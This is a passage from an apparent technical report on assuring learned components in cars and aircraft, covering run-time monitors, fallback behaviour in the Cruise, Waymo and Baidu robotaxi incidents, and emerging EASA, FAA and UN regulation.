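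The 5% of familiar images that the detectors rejected is a serious problem too. At ten images a second, that is 30 false alarms a minute. Requiring five alarms in a row would cut this to about one in 90 hours if the images were independent, but neighbouring video frames are not. Waiting for five alarms also takes half a second, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 10 metres.

*Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) treats out-of-distribution detection as detecting a change over time. The detector keeps a running total that rises when the network predicts other vehicles' movements unusually badly and falls, but never below zero, when it predicts them well. The detector raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. Engineers can then state the average time between false alarms, which is more useful to a system designer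 than an error rate per image. A higher threshold lengthens that time but delays real detections.

The hardest inputs to detect are those that differ only slightly from familiar ones. Hodge and colleagues describe a detector that was over 90% accurate on such images, but it had the names of the unfamiliar classes, which a car's designers would not have. They also point out that an unfamiliar input is not necessarily dangerous. A network can also be wrong about an ordinary image that no such detector would flag.

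### Multiplying the failure rates

The case for run-time assurance rests largely on the claim that a trusted monitor lets an untrusted network do critical work. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) makes a strong version of this claim, that the network may still behave unexpectedly but the architecture ensures that this does not affect safety.

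If a network fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours and the monitor misses one failure in 1,000, the combination would fail dangerously once in 10 million hours. That rate would meet aviation's limit for hazardous failures, but it is 100 times the limit for catastrophic ones.

Multiplying the two rates is valid only if the failures are independent. Otherwise, the second number must be the monitor's miss rate when the network fails, which may be much higher than its overall miss rate. If 1% of the network's failures happen in glare that also blinds the monitor, the monitor misses all of those and one in 1,000 of the rest, or about 1.1% in total. The combined failure rate then rises 11-fold, to about one in 900,000 hours.

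A monitor that uses the same camera as the learned component, or the same network's list of objects, is therefore a poor safeguard against perception errors. It can still catch a bad steering command when the measurements are correct. For the runway system, a monitor that located the aircraft by satellite or by the runway's radio beam would share far fewer causes of failure with the cameras. Different sensors can still fail together. Heavy snow, for example, affects both cameras and lidar.

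Measuring the monitor's miss rate is also difficult. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one failure in 1,000 takes about 3,000 network failures without a miss. If the network fails once every 10,000 hours, collecting that many failures would take 30 million hours. Engineers can insert faults, as Bansal and colleagues did, but the result then applies only to faults like those. Auto GCAS has a simple task and a good record, and the Air Force Research Laboratory estimates that it can prevent 98% of the crashes it was designed to prevent. The remaining one in 50 is still 20 times the miss rate in the calculation above.

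The claim is sound when engineers can define the danger using quantities that the monitor measures separately from the learned component, and when a backup can always recover. Height above mapped terrain meets the first condition, and so does distance to a large object that lidar can detect. Whether a child is about to run into the road does not, because a monitor that could predict this would need a network much like the one it was checking. Hobbs and colleagues themselves see run-time assurance as a way to supplement some confidence in the main controller, not replace it.

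Needless switching adds risk, even before counting the risks of what the vehicle does afterwards. Suppose the monitor brakes hard for no reason once in 1,000 hours, and the network really fails once in 10,000 hours. About ten of every eleven interventions are needless. If one needless stop in 1,000 leads to a rear-end collision, the monitor causes one crash per million hours, ten times the accident rate that was supposed to remain with the monitor in place.

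Designers can reduce false alarms by making the monitor wait longer or require more evidence, but this uses up the distance that the backup needs to recover. Uber accepted that tradeoff in Tempe, where the car travelled about 19 of its last 22 metres before the collision while a one-second delay held off emergency braking.

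## When the system gives up control, is its fallback safe?

After a monitor overrides a learned component, the vehicle needs a fallback action, such as braking, pulling over or handing control to a person. A *fail-safe* system can reach safety by stopping, but a *fail-operational* system has to keep working after a fault, at least for a while, because stopping at once is impossible or dangerous.

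### Who can simply stop?

The times below are rough estimates from typical speeds and braking rates.

| System | Fallback | Time it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Car | Brake in its lane or pull over | About 3 seconds to stop from 45 mph, perhaps 10 or more to pull over |
| High-speed train | Brake on track that the signalling keeps clear | About 2 minutes (and 5 km) from 300 km/h |
| Aircraft in flight | Switch to backup controls or pilots, then land | Minutes near an airport, hours over an ocean |
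| Process plant | Shut off feeds and heating, keep cooling | Seconds to days, depending on the process |

Trains come closest to being fail-safe, though a train on fire in a tunnel may be safer if it keeps moving until it leaves the tunnel. A chemical reactor can keep heating itself after its feeds close, so its cooling must be fail-operational even if the rest of the plant is not. An aircraft has to keep flying until it lands, and a few light aircraft can now fly and land themselves with Garmin Autoland, which a later section covers.

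The runway system described earlier is also fail-operational, although the aircraft is already on the ground. At 60 m/s and 2 degrees off course, the aircraft drifts sideways at about 2 metres per second, so it would leave a 45-metre-wide runway in roughly ten seconds. Braking to a halt takes longer than that, so something has to keep steering until the aircraft stops.

Cars are in between. A stopped car may be safe, but it must steer and brake for several seconds to get there.

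### The minimal risk condition

Automated vehicle engineers call the end point of a fallback a *minimal risk condition*. SAE's standard J3016 defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that, despite the name, the risk need not be the lowest available. A car stopped in the middle lane of a motorway could qualify. J3016 is also explicitly not a safety standard.

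Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, graded its cars' condition by how much driving ability remained. The grades appear in an investigation that Cruise commissioned from the engineering firm Exponent and later made public (Cruise, 2024).

| Grade | Condition | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless fault | Carry on until the end of the shift |
| 2 | Tolerable fault in a safety system | Finish the trip under stricter limits, then return to base |
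| 3 | Reduced driving performance | Pull over and park |
| 4 | Main driving system partly lost | Backup system slows the car gradually and steers it clear of places such as intersections |
| 5 | Main driving system wholly lost | Stop quickly in the lane |

The scale is sensible for faults inside the car, but it barely covers the car's surroundings. In Cruise's worst accident, the car had no fault to grade until its fallback was already causing harm.

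### San Francisco, 2 October 2023

A driverless Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light at night while a pedestrian was crossing the far side of the junction against the signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's, where the Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking. Exponent reconstructed what happened next, measuring time from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

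| Seconds | Speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | The car begins to brake and steer right |
| 0 | 18.6 | The car hits her, and its software registers a side impact |
| 0.23 | – | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | 0 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | – | The car moves off again to pull over |
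| 5.8 | – | A mismatch between the wheels' rotation triggers a stop |
| 8.8 | 0 | The car comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph |

The software chose its response partly by where the impact was. It should have made an emergency stop and stayed put after a frontal collision with a person, but it treated this collision as a side impact and pulled over. The software located an impact using the object's last tracked position. The lidar sensors it relied on detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it.

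The car was already in the outermost lane, where the pull-over manoeuvre should have ended immediately. But a second error had left that lane's edge mislabelled in the map, so the software rejected the spot and drove on.

The collision software treated every object other than a vehicle as a person, so better recognition of pedestrians would not have prevented the dragging. Exponent found no hardware failure or software malfunction that contributed. A side camera had the pedestrian's legs in view the whole time, but the software neither classified nor tracked them.

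Exponent judged that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too, but would not have driven on without finding out what had happened. It also calculated that the car could have avoided her by commanding the brakes as soon as she landed in its lane.

Pulling over is a good response to a scraped door because it clears the road. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have designed its cars to do this partly because of criticism of earlier incidents, in which stranded cars blocked traffic. He recommends that the car wait briefly for remote staff after any detected collision. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car had waited only a twentieth of a second before moving. Blocking a lane for a few more seconds seems a minor drawback.

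Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers 950 driving systems and estimates that a collision like the October crash, with a risk of serious injury, could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, there would be between 3 and 27 such collisions over the 271 million miles Waymo has now driven. Cruise's software update would have kept the car stationary in the October crash.

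### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm before they cross. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the requests came in a spike, and some cars sat in the road waiting for answers.

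Waymo's filing with the state regulator lists 1,593 stoppages. Each lasted at least two minutes, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. Some cars stopped more than once, since just over 800 entered the blackout area, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Accounts that imply 1,593 separate cars stopped are therefore wrong. The stoppages are compatible with Waymo's figure of 7,000 successful crossings, since a car can wait several minutes and then cross.

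People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire. The city's emergency staff called Waymo's hotline 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold.

Waymo has about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for its entire fleet, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*. The fleet had more than 2,500 cars, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Suppose each car normally sends one request an hour and each takes 30 seconds to answer. These requests keep about 21 assistants busy, leaving 49 free. If 800 more cars request help at once, those 49 need about eight minutes to answer them all. Meanwhile, the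 waiting cars block the road, which may cause other cars to request help.

Extra staff would have helped only the cars that could still reach them. CBS News reports that mobile service failed and cars lost contact with base, although Waymo blames the backlog. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without a connection, and he blamed regulators for requiring one. Koopman instead blamed Waymo, telling Fortune (2025) that the episode was an "operational management failure" and that the company should have suspended service as soon as its cars got into difficulty.

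Waymo told the city that it had kept going so that passengers could finish their trips. That is reasonable for a single car, but it left more cars in an area where each was more likely to get stuck.

Waymo has since given its cars information about regional outages so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. It has also introduced a system for prioritising problems and given its hotline staff more training. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that it has arranged an open line to the city for large events. Fewer requests from the cars should shorten the queues, but they also mean fewer of the human checks that Waymo introduced as a precaution. The company therefore needs evidence that its cars cross dark junctions safely without those checks.

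### Wuhan and the Fourth of July

On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in Wuhan. Some stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road with traffic passing on both sides, and passengers were afraid to get out, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). One car's screen displayed a message that staff would arrive within five minutes, but nobody came. Police reported no injuries.

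The police blamed a "system malfunction". 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), a Chinese news report, mentions a fault in a cloud system, which would explain why so many cars stopped together. But as of July neither Baidu nor the government had published details of the cause, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). China stopped issuing new robotaxi permits in April and resumed after an industry-wide review ended in late June. Baidu's cars were back in service in three Wuhan districts by 3 August.

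San Francisco had more trouble on 4 July 2026, when Waymo cars got stuck in holiday gridlock and some ran down their batteries (Clark, *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*, 2026). The mayor then asked for statewide standards for robotaxis during major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026).

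### Why a safe stop can become a hazard

A fallback has its own operational design domain, which developers can easily forget to write down. Pulling over is safe only if there is free space at the roadside, the map is accurate and nobody is under the car. Waiting for a remote worker is safe only if the car can stand still safely where it is, the connection works and someone is free to answer. If the battery is running down, the car can stand still only for a limited time.

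The fallback may also depend on the component that has failed. Cruise's car lost track of the pedestrian, then relied on the same faulty tracking to decide whether it could move. Braking in the lane is cruder than pulling over but needs much less perception, so it is often the better choice just after a collision.

Fleets add another problem because a power cut or server fault triggers the same fallback in hundreds of cars within minutes, often while ambulances and fire engines need the same streets. When breakdowns are independent, a stopped car is only a nuisance that drivers steer around. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, some Waymo cars were blocking one another in December. Clearing them might have required moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and the remote staff treat each car separately.

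### What a remote person can do

Waymo's remote staff answer questions while the car continues to drive itself. Remote help can work well when the car is stationary, but it is too slow to prevent an imminent collision. A car at 20 m/s travels 100 metres in the five seconds that Cruise's staff took to connect.

Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Reuters that the federal government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. This backup would ease a backlog, but a car with no signal would still need a fallback that it can complete alone.

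Aircraft developers face the same choice. EASA's proposed Issue 3 covers "advanced automation" both with a human user present remotely and with no human user present during the operation. If a person is present remotely, the developer has to account for the radio link and the person's workload and response time, and the aircraft still needs a plan for losing the link. Having nobody present removes those dependencies, but the onboard fallback must then handle everything the person would have.

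### Testing the fallback

*Fault injection* means deliberately causing faults, in a simulator or on a test track, to see how the system responds. Engineers might cover a camera, corrupt a map, cut the phone link or delay a remote worker's answer. They should also inject faults while the fallback is already under way.

Testing one fault at a time could have missed the Cruise problem, because the dragging required both a map error and a misjudged impact. The car would probably have stayed put if it had only misjudged the impact, and it would have made an emergency stop if only the map had been wrong. A simulator can run the 4,950 pairs in a list of 100 possible faults, but the list also contains 161,700 combinations of three.

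Engineers also have to test the fallback in the right situations. Koopman reports that Cruise staff used the phrase "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether the car could have tracked a pedestrian in such a crash. By the rule of three, 300 trials without a failure would support a claim that a fallback works at least 99% of the time, but only if the trials represent the situations it will face.

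A *timing budget* adds up how long the system takes to detect a fault, choose a response and finish the manoeuvre, then compares the total with the time before harm could follow. Suppose a car loses all its sensors at 20 m/s and can rely on its last picture of the road for 3 seconds, after which something might have moved into its path. Detecting the loss takes half a second and braking at 6 m/s² takes 3.3 seconds, so the car is still moving after the 3 seconds are up. The designers can limit the car to 15 m/s, which cuts braking to 2.5 seconds and the total to 3, or fit a second set of sensors that is unlikely to fail with the first. Without working sensors, pulling over would take too long at either speed.

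Fleet tests need to simulate many cars together, along with the people who support them. A blackout test could put 800 cars among dark traffic signals, disconnect half the cars and give the rest 49 remote workers. Engineers would measure how long the last car blocks a lane and whether a fire engine can get through. They could then compare policies, such as sending no new cars into the area once requests for help pass a threshold, or having cars leave the junction before they ask for help.

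The test should also cover retrieval. If a crew needs half an hour per car, ten crews would take more than three hours to move 63 cars. Simulation won't show whether anyone answers the hotline, so companies and cities also need drills with real staff. Koopman told Reuters that, after the blackout, regulators should require proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake, which could cut power and phone service while blocking the roads that retrieval crews need.

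## What have regulators approved, and on what evidence?

About 8,000 robotaxis were running in China and the United States by the end of 2025, according to figures in The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026), but governments did not adopt the first international safety rules for such cars until June 2026. Aviation regulators began with guidance, which EASA has published for learned components since 2021. Accounts published up to September 2026 describe no safety-critical learned component that has been approved in civil aviation, only projects working towards approval.

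### Rules first or products first

EASA's AI roadmaps of 2020 and 2023 put common terms, policy and assurance objectives before the first approvals. The FAA, which began formal work on the subject around 2022, started with individual products instead. When an applicant proposes something that existing rules don't cover, the FAA and the applicant agree on how to show compliance and record it in a document called an issue paper. In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA expects broader standards only after a number of such cases. It also favours starting where mistakes would do the least harm, with advisory functions, experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights.

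Like the FAA, EASA has not finished its rules, so it also handles its first applicants individually, through special conditions based on its draft guidance. The main difference is that an EASA applicant can read a list of objectives in advance, while an FAA applicant has to negotiate one.

Rules written before anyone has certified a product may require the wrong evidence. Case-by-case agreements avoid that, but they help the next applicant only if that applicant can see them and has a similar product. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, want both agencies to publish more detailed papers for common uses. They warn that having to certify a product twice, on different evidence, could make machine learning in aircraft too expensive to be worthwhile. Manufacturers have an interest in saying so, but duplicated work on data, tests and records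 would be a real expense for functions as modest as those now under review.

### EASA's AI levels

In a September 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific authorities, EASA described four levels of AI application, based on how the work is divided between the AI and a person.

| AI level | What the AI does | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers or analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Sorting sensor recordings for storage |
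| 1 | Helps a person to gather information, analyse it or decide | Pointing out nearby aircraft to a pilot |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under a person's oversight | Choosing and flying a diversion while the pilot watches |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time | Flying a drone that nobody is watching |

These AI levels are separate from assurance levels A to E, which depend on how bad a failure would be. An AI Level 1 aid can still need a high assurance level if a pilot could lose the aircraft by believing a wrong answer from it. The runway system that steers for incapacitated pilots is at assurance level A and would probably be at AI Level 3.

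EASA's 2024 concept paper covers Levels 1 and 2. The proposed Issue 3 adds Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI (programs that reason with explicit facts and rules). Comments closed on 12 August 2026, and EASA describes Issue 3 as the last concept paper planned under its current roadmap.

EASA's concept papers are guidance, and to turn them into regulation the agency published a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It proposes general specifications on AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or work with them. Comments closed in March 2026, but EASA had not published its responses by September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal, planned for 2026, is meant to adapt the general specifications to individual parts of aviation, but Ryan still described it as future work in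 September. An applicant in late 2026 is therefore working from a proposal, a concept paper and a draft concept paper.

EASA keeps learned components out of assurance levels A and B for now, and accepts only networks trained offline on labelled examples. A network must meet the full rigour of its assigned level even if it is a small part of a larger system. This seems to limit what a developer could gain from the run-time assurance designs described earlier, in which a trusted monitor lets the learned component meet a lower standard.

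EASA applies a similar principle to AI tools that engineers use on the ground. A tool may need no approval if someone independently checks everything it produces. When people rely on its output unchecked in safety-related work, EASA wants the tool qualified to a standard that matches the risk.

### A joint standard that is still a draft

Both agencies need a common standard for machine learning like the one DO-178C provides for ordinary software. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE has been working on one, called ED-324/ARP6983, since 2019. In August 2025 the committee was dealing with about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and hoped to publish in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). In late October 2026, EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

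The first issue of the standard will cover only frozen models trained by supervised learning, in aircraft and in air traffic control, and will leave out information security and human factors. Developers must still carry out a functional hazard assessment, and they cannot use the standard if the result is above level C. The committee presents this limit as protection against the unknowns of a new technology. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee's members have not agreed on any initial guidance for levels A and B.

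A second issue of the standard is meant to cover more techniques, including reinforcement learning, but EUROCAE does not expect even a preliminary report on what reinforcement learning would require before mid-2027. The committee originally planned to release worked examples showing companies how to apply the first issue in the second quarter of 2026. Their target date is now also mid-2027, so early users may have the standard for six months before they have the examples.

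### The aviation cases so far

Collins Aerospace got furthest with the FAA by choosing an easy case. Its Recommended Cruise Level function suggests efficient altitudes to the pilot, who can ignore them, so it needs only assurance level D. The function uses a compact neural network to replace an algorithm that takes a lot of computing. Collins described the network, its operational design domain, the training data and process, and the test results. The FAA then approved an issue paper setting out how such evidence could satisfy several of its equipment standards.

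The choice of function made the evidence much easier to produce, because a conventional algorithm already computes the recommended altitude. Engineers can generate as many correct answers as they like and compare the network's output with them, as the developers of ACAS Xu could with their lookup table. No such algorithm exists for recognising a runway in a photograph, so the agreement is a useful precedent for networks that approximate slow calculations but much less useful for perception. It also covers only how to show compliance and does not certify the finished product.

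PilotEye, developed by Daedalean with the American avionics maker Avidyne, is a harder test because it depends on perception. It uses a camera on the aircraft to look for gliders, birds, parachutes and other hazards that may not broadcast their position, and alerts the pilot. The FAA and EASA are reviewing it in parallel, and each is following the other's progress. According to AOPA's *Daedalean PilotEye*, the system had passed two of four audits, and the third was due to begin in summer 2025. The first two audits usually cover plans and development, and the third covers verification, so the regulators had not yet judged the verification evidence. Most of the difficulties described earlier in this report concern that evidence.

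A missed detection also has milder consequences than it would in a landing system. If PilotEye fails to warn a pilot about a glider, the pilot is no worse off than without it, unless the system has made them look out of the window less. The certifiers can therefore concentrate on distraction and overconfidence, as well as on how often the network is wrong.

EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, thought a traffic detector might be certified early in 2026, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expected runway-overrun alerting, which warns the crew when the aircraft may not be able to stop before the end of the runway, to be certified first.

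Regulators appear to have granted neither approval by September 2026. AOPA reported in autumn 2025 that no regulator had certified any safety-critical AI for civil aviation. EASA's September 2026 paper lists its guidance, research and proposed rules but no certified product, and describes AI assistance for aircrew as something people are exploring. This evidence is indirect, because a policy summary need not mention every certificate, but EASA would have had good reason to mention its first. The drone maker Destinus agreed to buy Daedalean in August 2025 and intends to use its technology in unmanned aircraft, so Daedalean's plans may have changed.

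In July 2026, Paul and colleagues published a study of how one might argue for a runway alignment system at the much higher level A. Nobody has applied to certify the system, and the researchers call for further work to make the method robust and practical.

All three products on their way to approval advise a pilot rather than steer the aircraft. The same preference for advisory systems appeared at EASA's AI conference in September 2026, where one competition finalist was a cockpit decision aid whose maker promised that "the pilot remains the decision-maker".

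### The UN rules for automated driving

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body, adopted safety rules for cars that do all the driving under declared conditions. The rules also cover cars that can hand control back to a driver, but not driver-assistance systems such as adaptive cruise control.

The forum held two votes because two treaties are involved. Countries that apply a regulation under the 1958 agreement must accept one another's approvals, so a car approved in one can be sold in the rest. The EU, Japan and Britain use this system. The 1998 agreement includes the United States, China and Canada, and produces templates that each country may choose to turn into national law. According to The Straits Times, more than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 agreement voted on the first text, all in favour, and 13 countries backed the text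 under the 1998 agreement.

Draft Regulation No. 185 will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties to the 1958 agreement object. In its legal notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave them six months to respond. Blocking the regulation would take objections from 13 of the 62 parties, which is unlikely after a unanimous vote, though a single country can still opt out for itself. The timetable matches the January 2027 date that a UN official gave the news agency AFP, not the start in about a month reported in Global Issues' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a reprint of a UN News story.

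The regulation contains few pass-or-fail tests for cars. A Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group said it relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the main duties in the draft. The failures from earlier sections are examples of what each duty might catch.

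| Duty | What the manufacturer must do | What it might catch or explain |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management system | Run audited safety processes from development to the end of service | Uber's weak supervision of its test operators |
| Safety case | Argue, with evidence, that the car poses no unreasonable risk | Cruise's reliance on faulty tracking after a collision |
| Credible testing | Combine simulation, track and road tests, and show how far the simulator can be trusted | Simulated brakes that work better than real ones |
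| In-service monitoring | Investigate safety-related events, report them and learn from them | Waymo cars passing stopped school buses |
| Data recording | Store safety data securely, in standard formats that investigators can retrieve | The last seconds before the crash in Tempe |

An authority can also demand demonstrations, audits or more tests if it doubts the evidence. The draft describes the required behaviour in words. For example, the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", and the system must try to reduce the severity of collisions it cannot avoid. Sidley found no numerical limits on performance.

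The general standard is a "competent and careful human driver". This is stricter than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. It is also harder to measure, because police statistics do not separate careful drivers' crashes from everyone else's. A draft of the official guidance, listed as GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply the standard and does not presume that any one approach is better than another.

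Judging individual events against this driver can be easier than estimating a rate. Judged by Exponent's account of what a reasonable human would have done, the Cruise car in San Francisco might have met the standard until impact, but it clearly failed two seconds later.

Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, calls the UN approach technology-neutral. It assesses the whole car and its manufacturer, whatever kind of software the car uses. A road authority could in principle approve a car without asking how many night images its pedestrian detector was trained on, if other evidence in the safety case was persuasive. EASA's guidance, by contrast, sets objectives for the data, training and conversion of the learned component itself.

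### Approval in advance, or recall afterwards

In Europe, an authority examines a vehicle design before anyone may sell it, a process called *type approval*. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles. In the United States, manufacturers *self-certify* that a vehicle meets the federal safety standards, and the regulator, NHTSA, steps in if it later finds a violation or a defect.

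Self-certification works best when a standard specifies exactly what to measure. US law requires federal standards to be objective, so two laboratories testing the same brakes should get the same result. A safety case cannot meet that requirement, because two competent reviewers may disagree about whether its argument is convincing. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its own regulations, although NHTSA led the American delegation and asked for public comments on the draft in January 2026.

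As of May 2026, the United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving systems, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Existing standards cover features such as brakes, lights and crash protection, so a car can meet them even if its software drives badly. Some states require permits. At the federal level, much of the detailed public evidence about robotaxi software has come from recall filings and crash investigations, after the cars had begun carrying passengers. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in Congress in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's powers and replace the differing state rules with a federal framework.

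China's representative told the UN working party that the country's regulation would follow the global text but add more detailed provisions. Britain is likely to use the UN rules for technical approval and to license operators separately under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024.

Type approval protects the public earlier, but only if the authority can judge what the manufacturer submits. An authority has much more room to be lenient when a rule requires a convincing argument than when it sets a maximum stopping distance, and every other country in the system must accept the result. In reply to a question from Switzerland, Britain's representative said that the regulation's requirements on an authority's competence apply only to countries that grant approvals, not to those that merely receive them. A manufacturer free to choose among granting authorities might pick the least demanding, so much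 depends on the guidance document that is supposed to keep their interpretations consistent.

### A safety case in miniature

A safety case links claims to evidence through arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claim. Suppose a robotaxi company wants to show that its cars behave safely after a collision. One branch of the case might look like this:

- **Main claim:** After hitting a person, the car stops and stays still until a remote worker has checked the scene.
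- **Argument:** The car stays still after any frontal impact, so it is enough that the three claims below are true.
- **Claim 1:** The car notices every impact with a person. *Evidence:* tests with dummies at many speeds and angles.
- **Claim 2:** It can tell a frontal impact from a side impact. *Evidence:* staged collisions and replays of recorded ones.
- **Claim 3:** Once it has registered a frontal impact, nothing releases the brakes. *Evidence:* code review and fault injection.

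This is close to the design that failed in San Francisco. A reviewer's job is to look for ways each claim could be false even though the evidence is sound. For Claim 2, the reviewer might ask how the car locates an impact when its sensors detect only part of the person. If it uses the last tracked position, the staged collisions have to include people the car has lost track of. The company could run those tests, or it could make the car stay still after *every* impact, which would make Claim 2 unnecessary. The second option would block a few lanes, but it would remove the weakest part of the argument.

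A written safety case can omit a hazard that the team never considered, such as a pedestrian lying beside the wheel, and a tidy document might still reassure people who ought to be worried.

UL 4600, a voluntary standard first published in the United States in 2020, is meant to reduce this danger. It requires a safety case for the complete autonomous product and lists many hazards and pitfalls that the case must address or explicitly rule out. It also requires independent assessment, and indicators that developers track in service to detect false claims in the safety case. For the robotaxi, one indicator might be the number of times a car moved after an impact before a person had checked. UL 4600 does not specify how safe the product must be.

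ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI components in road vehicles. It builds on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, described earlier. Developers derive safety requirements for the AI component, manage its data throughout its life and write an argument that it meets those requirements. That argument could support a claim in a UL 4600 case, such as that the car detects pedestrians at night. A related specification, ISO/TS 5083, covers the design, testing and later monitoring of the whole driving system. According to BSI's *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems*, ISO/TS 5083 exempts systems that were already in use or development when it was published, which would include many of the robotaxis now on the road.

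Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that AI strains the whole safety case method. Traditional safety cases depend on the system behaving as its designers specified, on analysts having found its hazards, and on the argument holding until the next design change. But developers of modern AI discover much of what a system can do only after training it. Some of the paper's examples are chatbots that suppliers update without notice, which should not happen to a frozen network in a car or an aircraft. The paper's point about comparison does apply there. Developers often argue that an AI system is no worse than what it replaces, but what it replaces, such as a human driver, may never have been certified.

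### The EU's AI and machinery laws

The EU AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, affects aircraft and cars indirectly, by amending the laws for those sectors so that future technical rules take account of its requirements for high-risk AI. EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 in response. Under the original Act, high-risk AI built into other regulated products had to comply from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to 2 August 2028 at the latest. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since entered into force, according to a headline carried by ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The separate Machinery Regulation, which covers factory machines and industrial robots, applies from 20 January 2027. It requires an outside body to assess safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine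 learning. That phrase fits adaptive models better than frozen ones, so manufacturers of frozen components may dispute whether they need the assessment.

### Process, tests or service record?

Regulators can judge a system by how its developer built it, how well it performs in tests, or what has happened since it entered service. They disagree about which evidence should count most.

In aviation, the FAA has complained that the draft joint standard emphasises process. The committee told an FAA meeting in August 2025 that the draft takes a "performance-based approach", with requirements on performance and data quality as well as on method. The disagreement is therefore partly about emphasis. It matters most when evidence about process conflicts with evidence about performance, for example when a network built with poor records does very well in tests. The FAA's position suggests accepting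 the network if the test results are good enough, whereas under the draft standard missing records would be a failure regardless of the results.

The rarer failures must be, the more testing it takes to show that they are rare enough. The rule of three gives a rough estimate of how much testing a network would need if its dangerous failures had to meet the FAA's limits for equipment.

| Assurance level | Allowed rate per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | For 100 aircraft flying non-stop |
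|---|---|---|---|
| D | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 30 hours |
| C | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 4 months |
| B | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 34 years |
| A | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 3,400 years |

The FAA does not assign failure rates to ordinary software, so developers don't have to run these tests. But given these figures, the regulators' cutoff seems sensible, whatever their stated reasons. A determined developer could show by testing alone that a network is good enough for levels C and D, but no practical amount of testing would be enough for levels B and A. There the regulator would have to trust the development process, a mathematical proof or a separate safeguard. If people are unsure about the process itself, more documentation of it won't help much.

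For cars, the AAMVA (2026), which represents American state motor vehicle administrators, supports performance-based requirements over prescriptive ones, as the FAA does. But the UN text it commented on contains no performance figures and requires audited processes as well as results. The FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed the new rules as a beginning but warned against treating them as "definitive validation of this technology" (*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, 2026).

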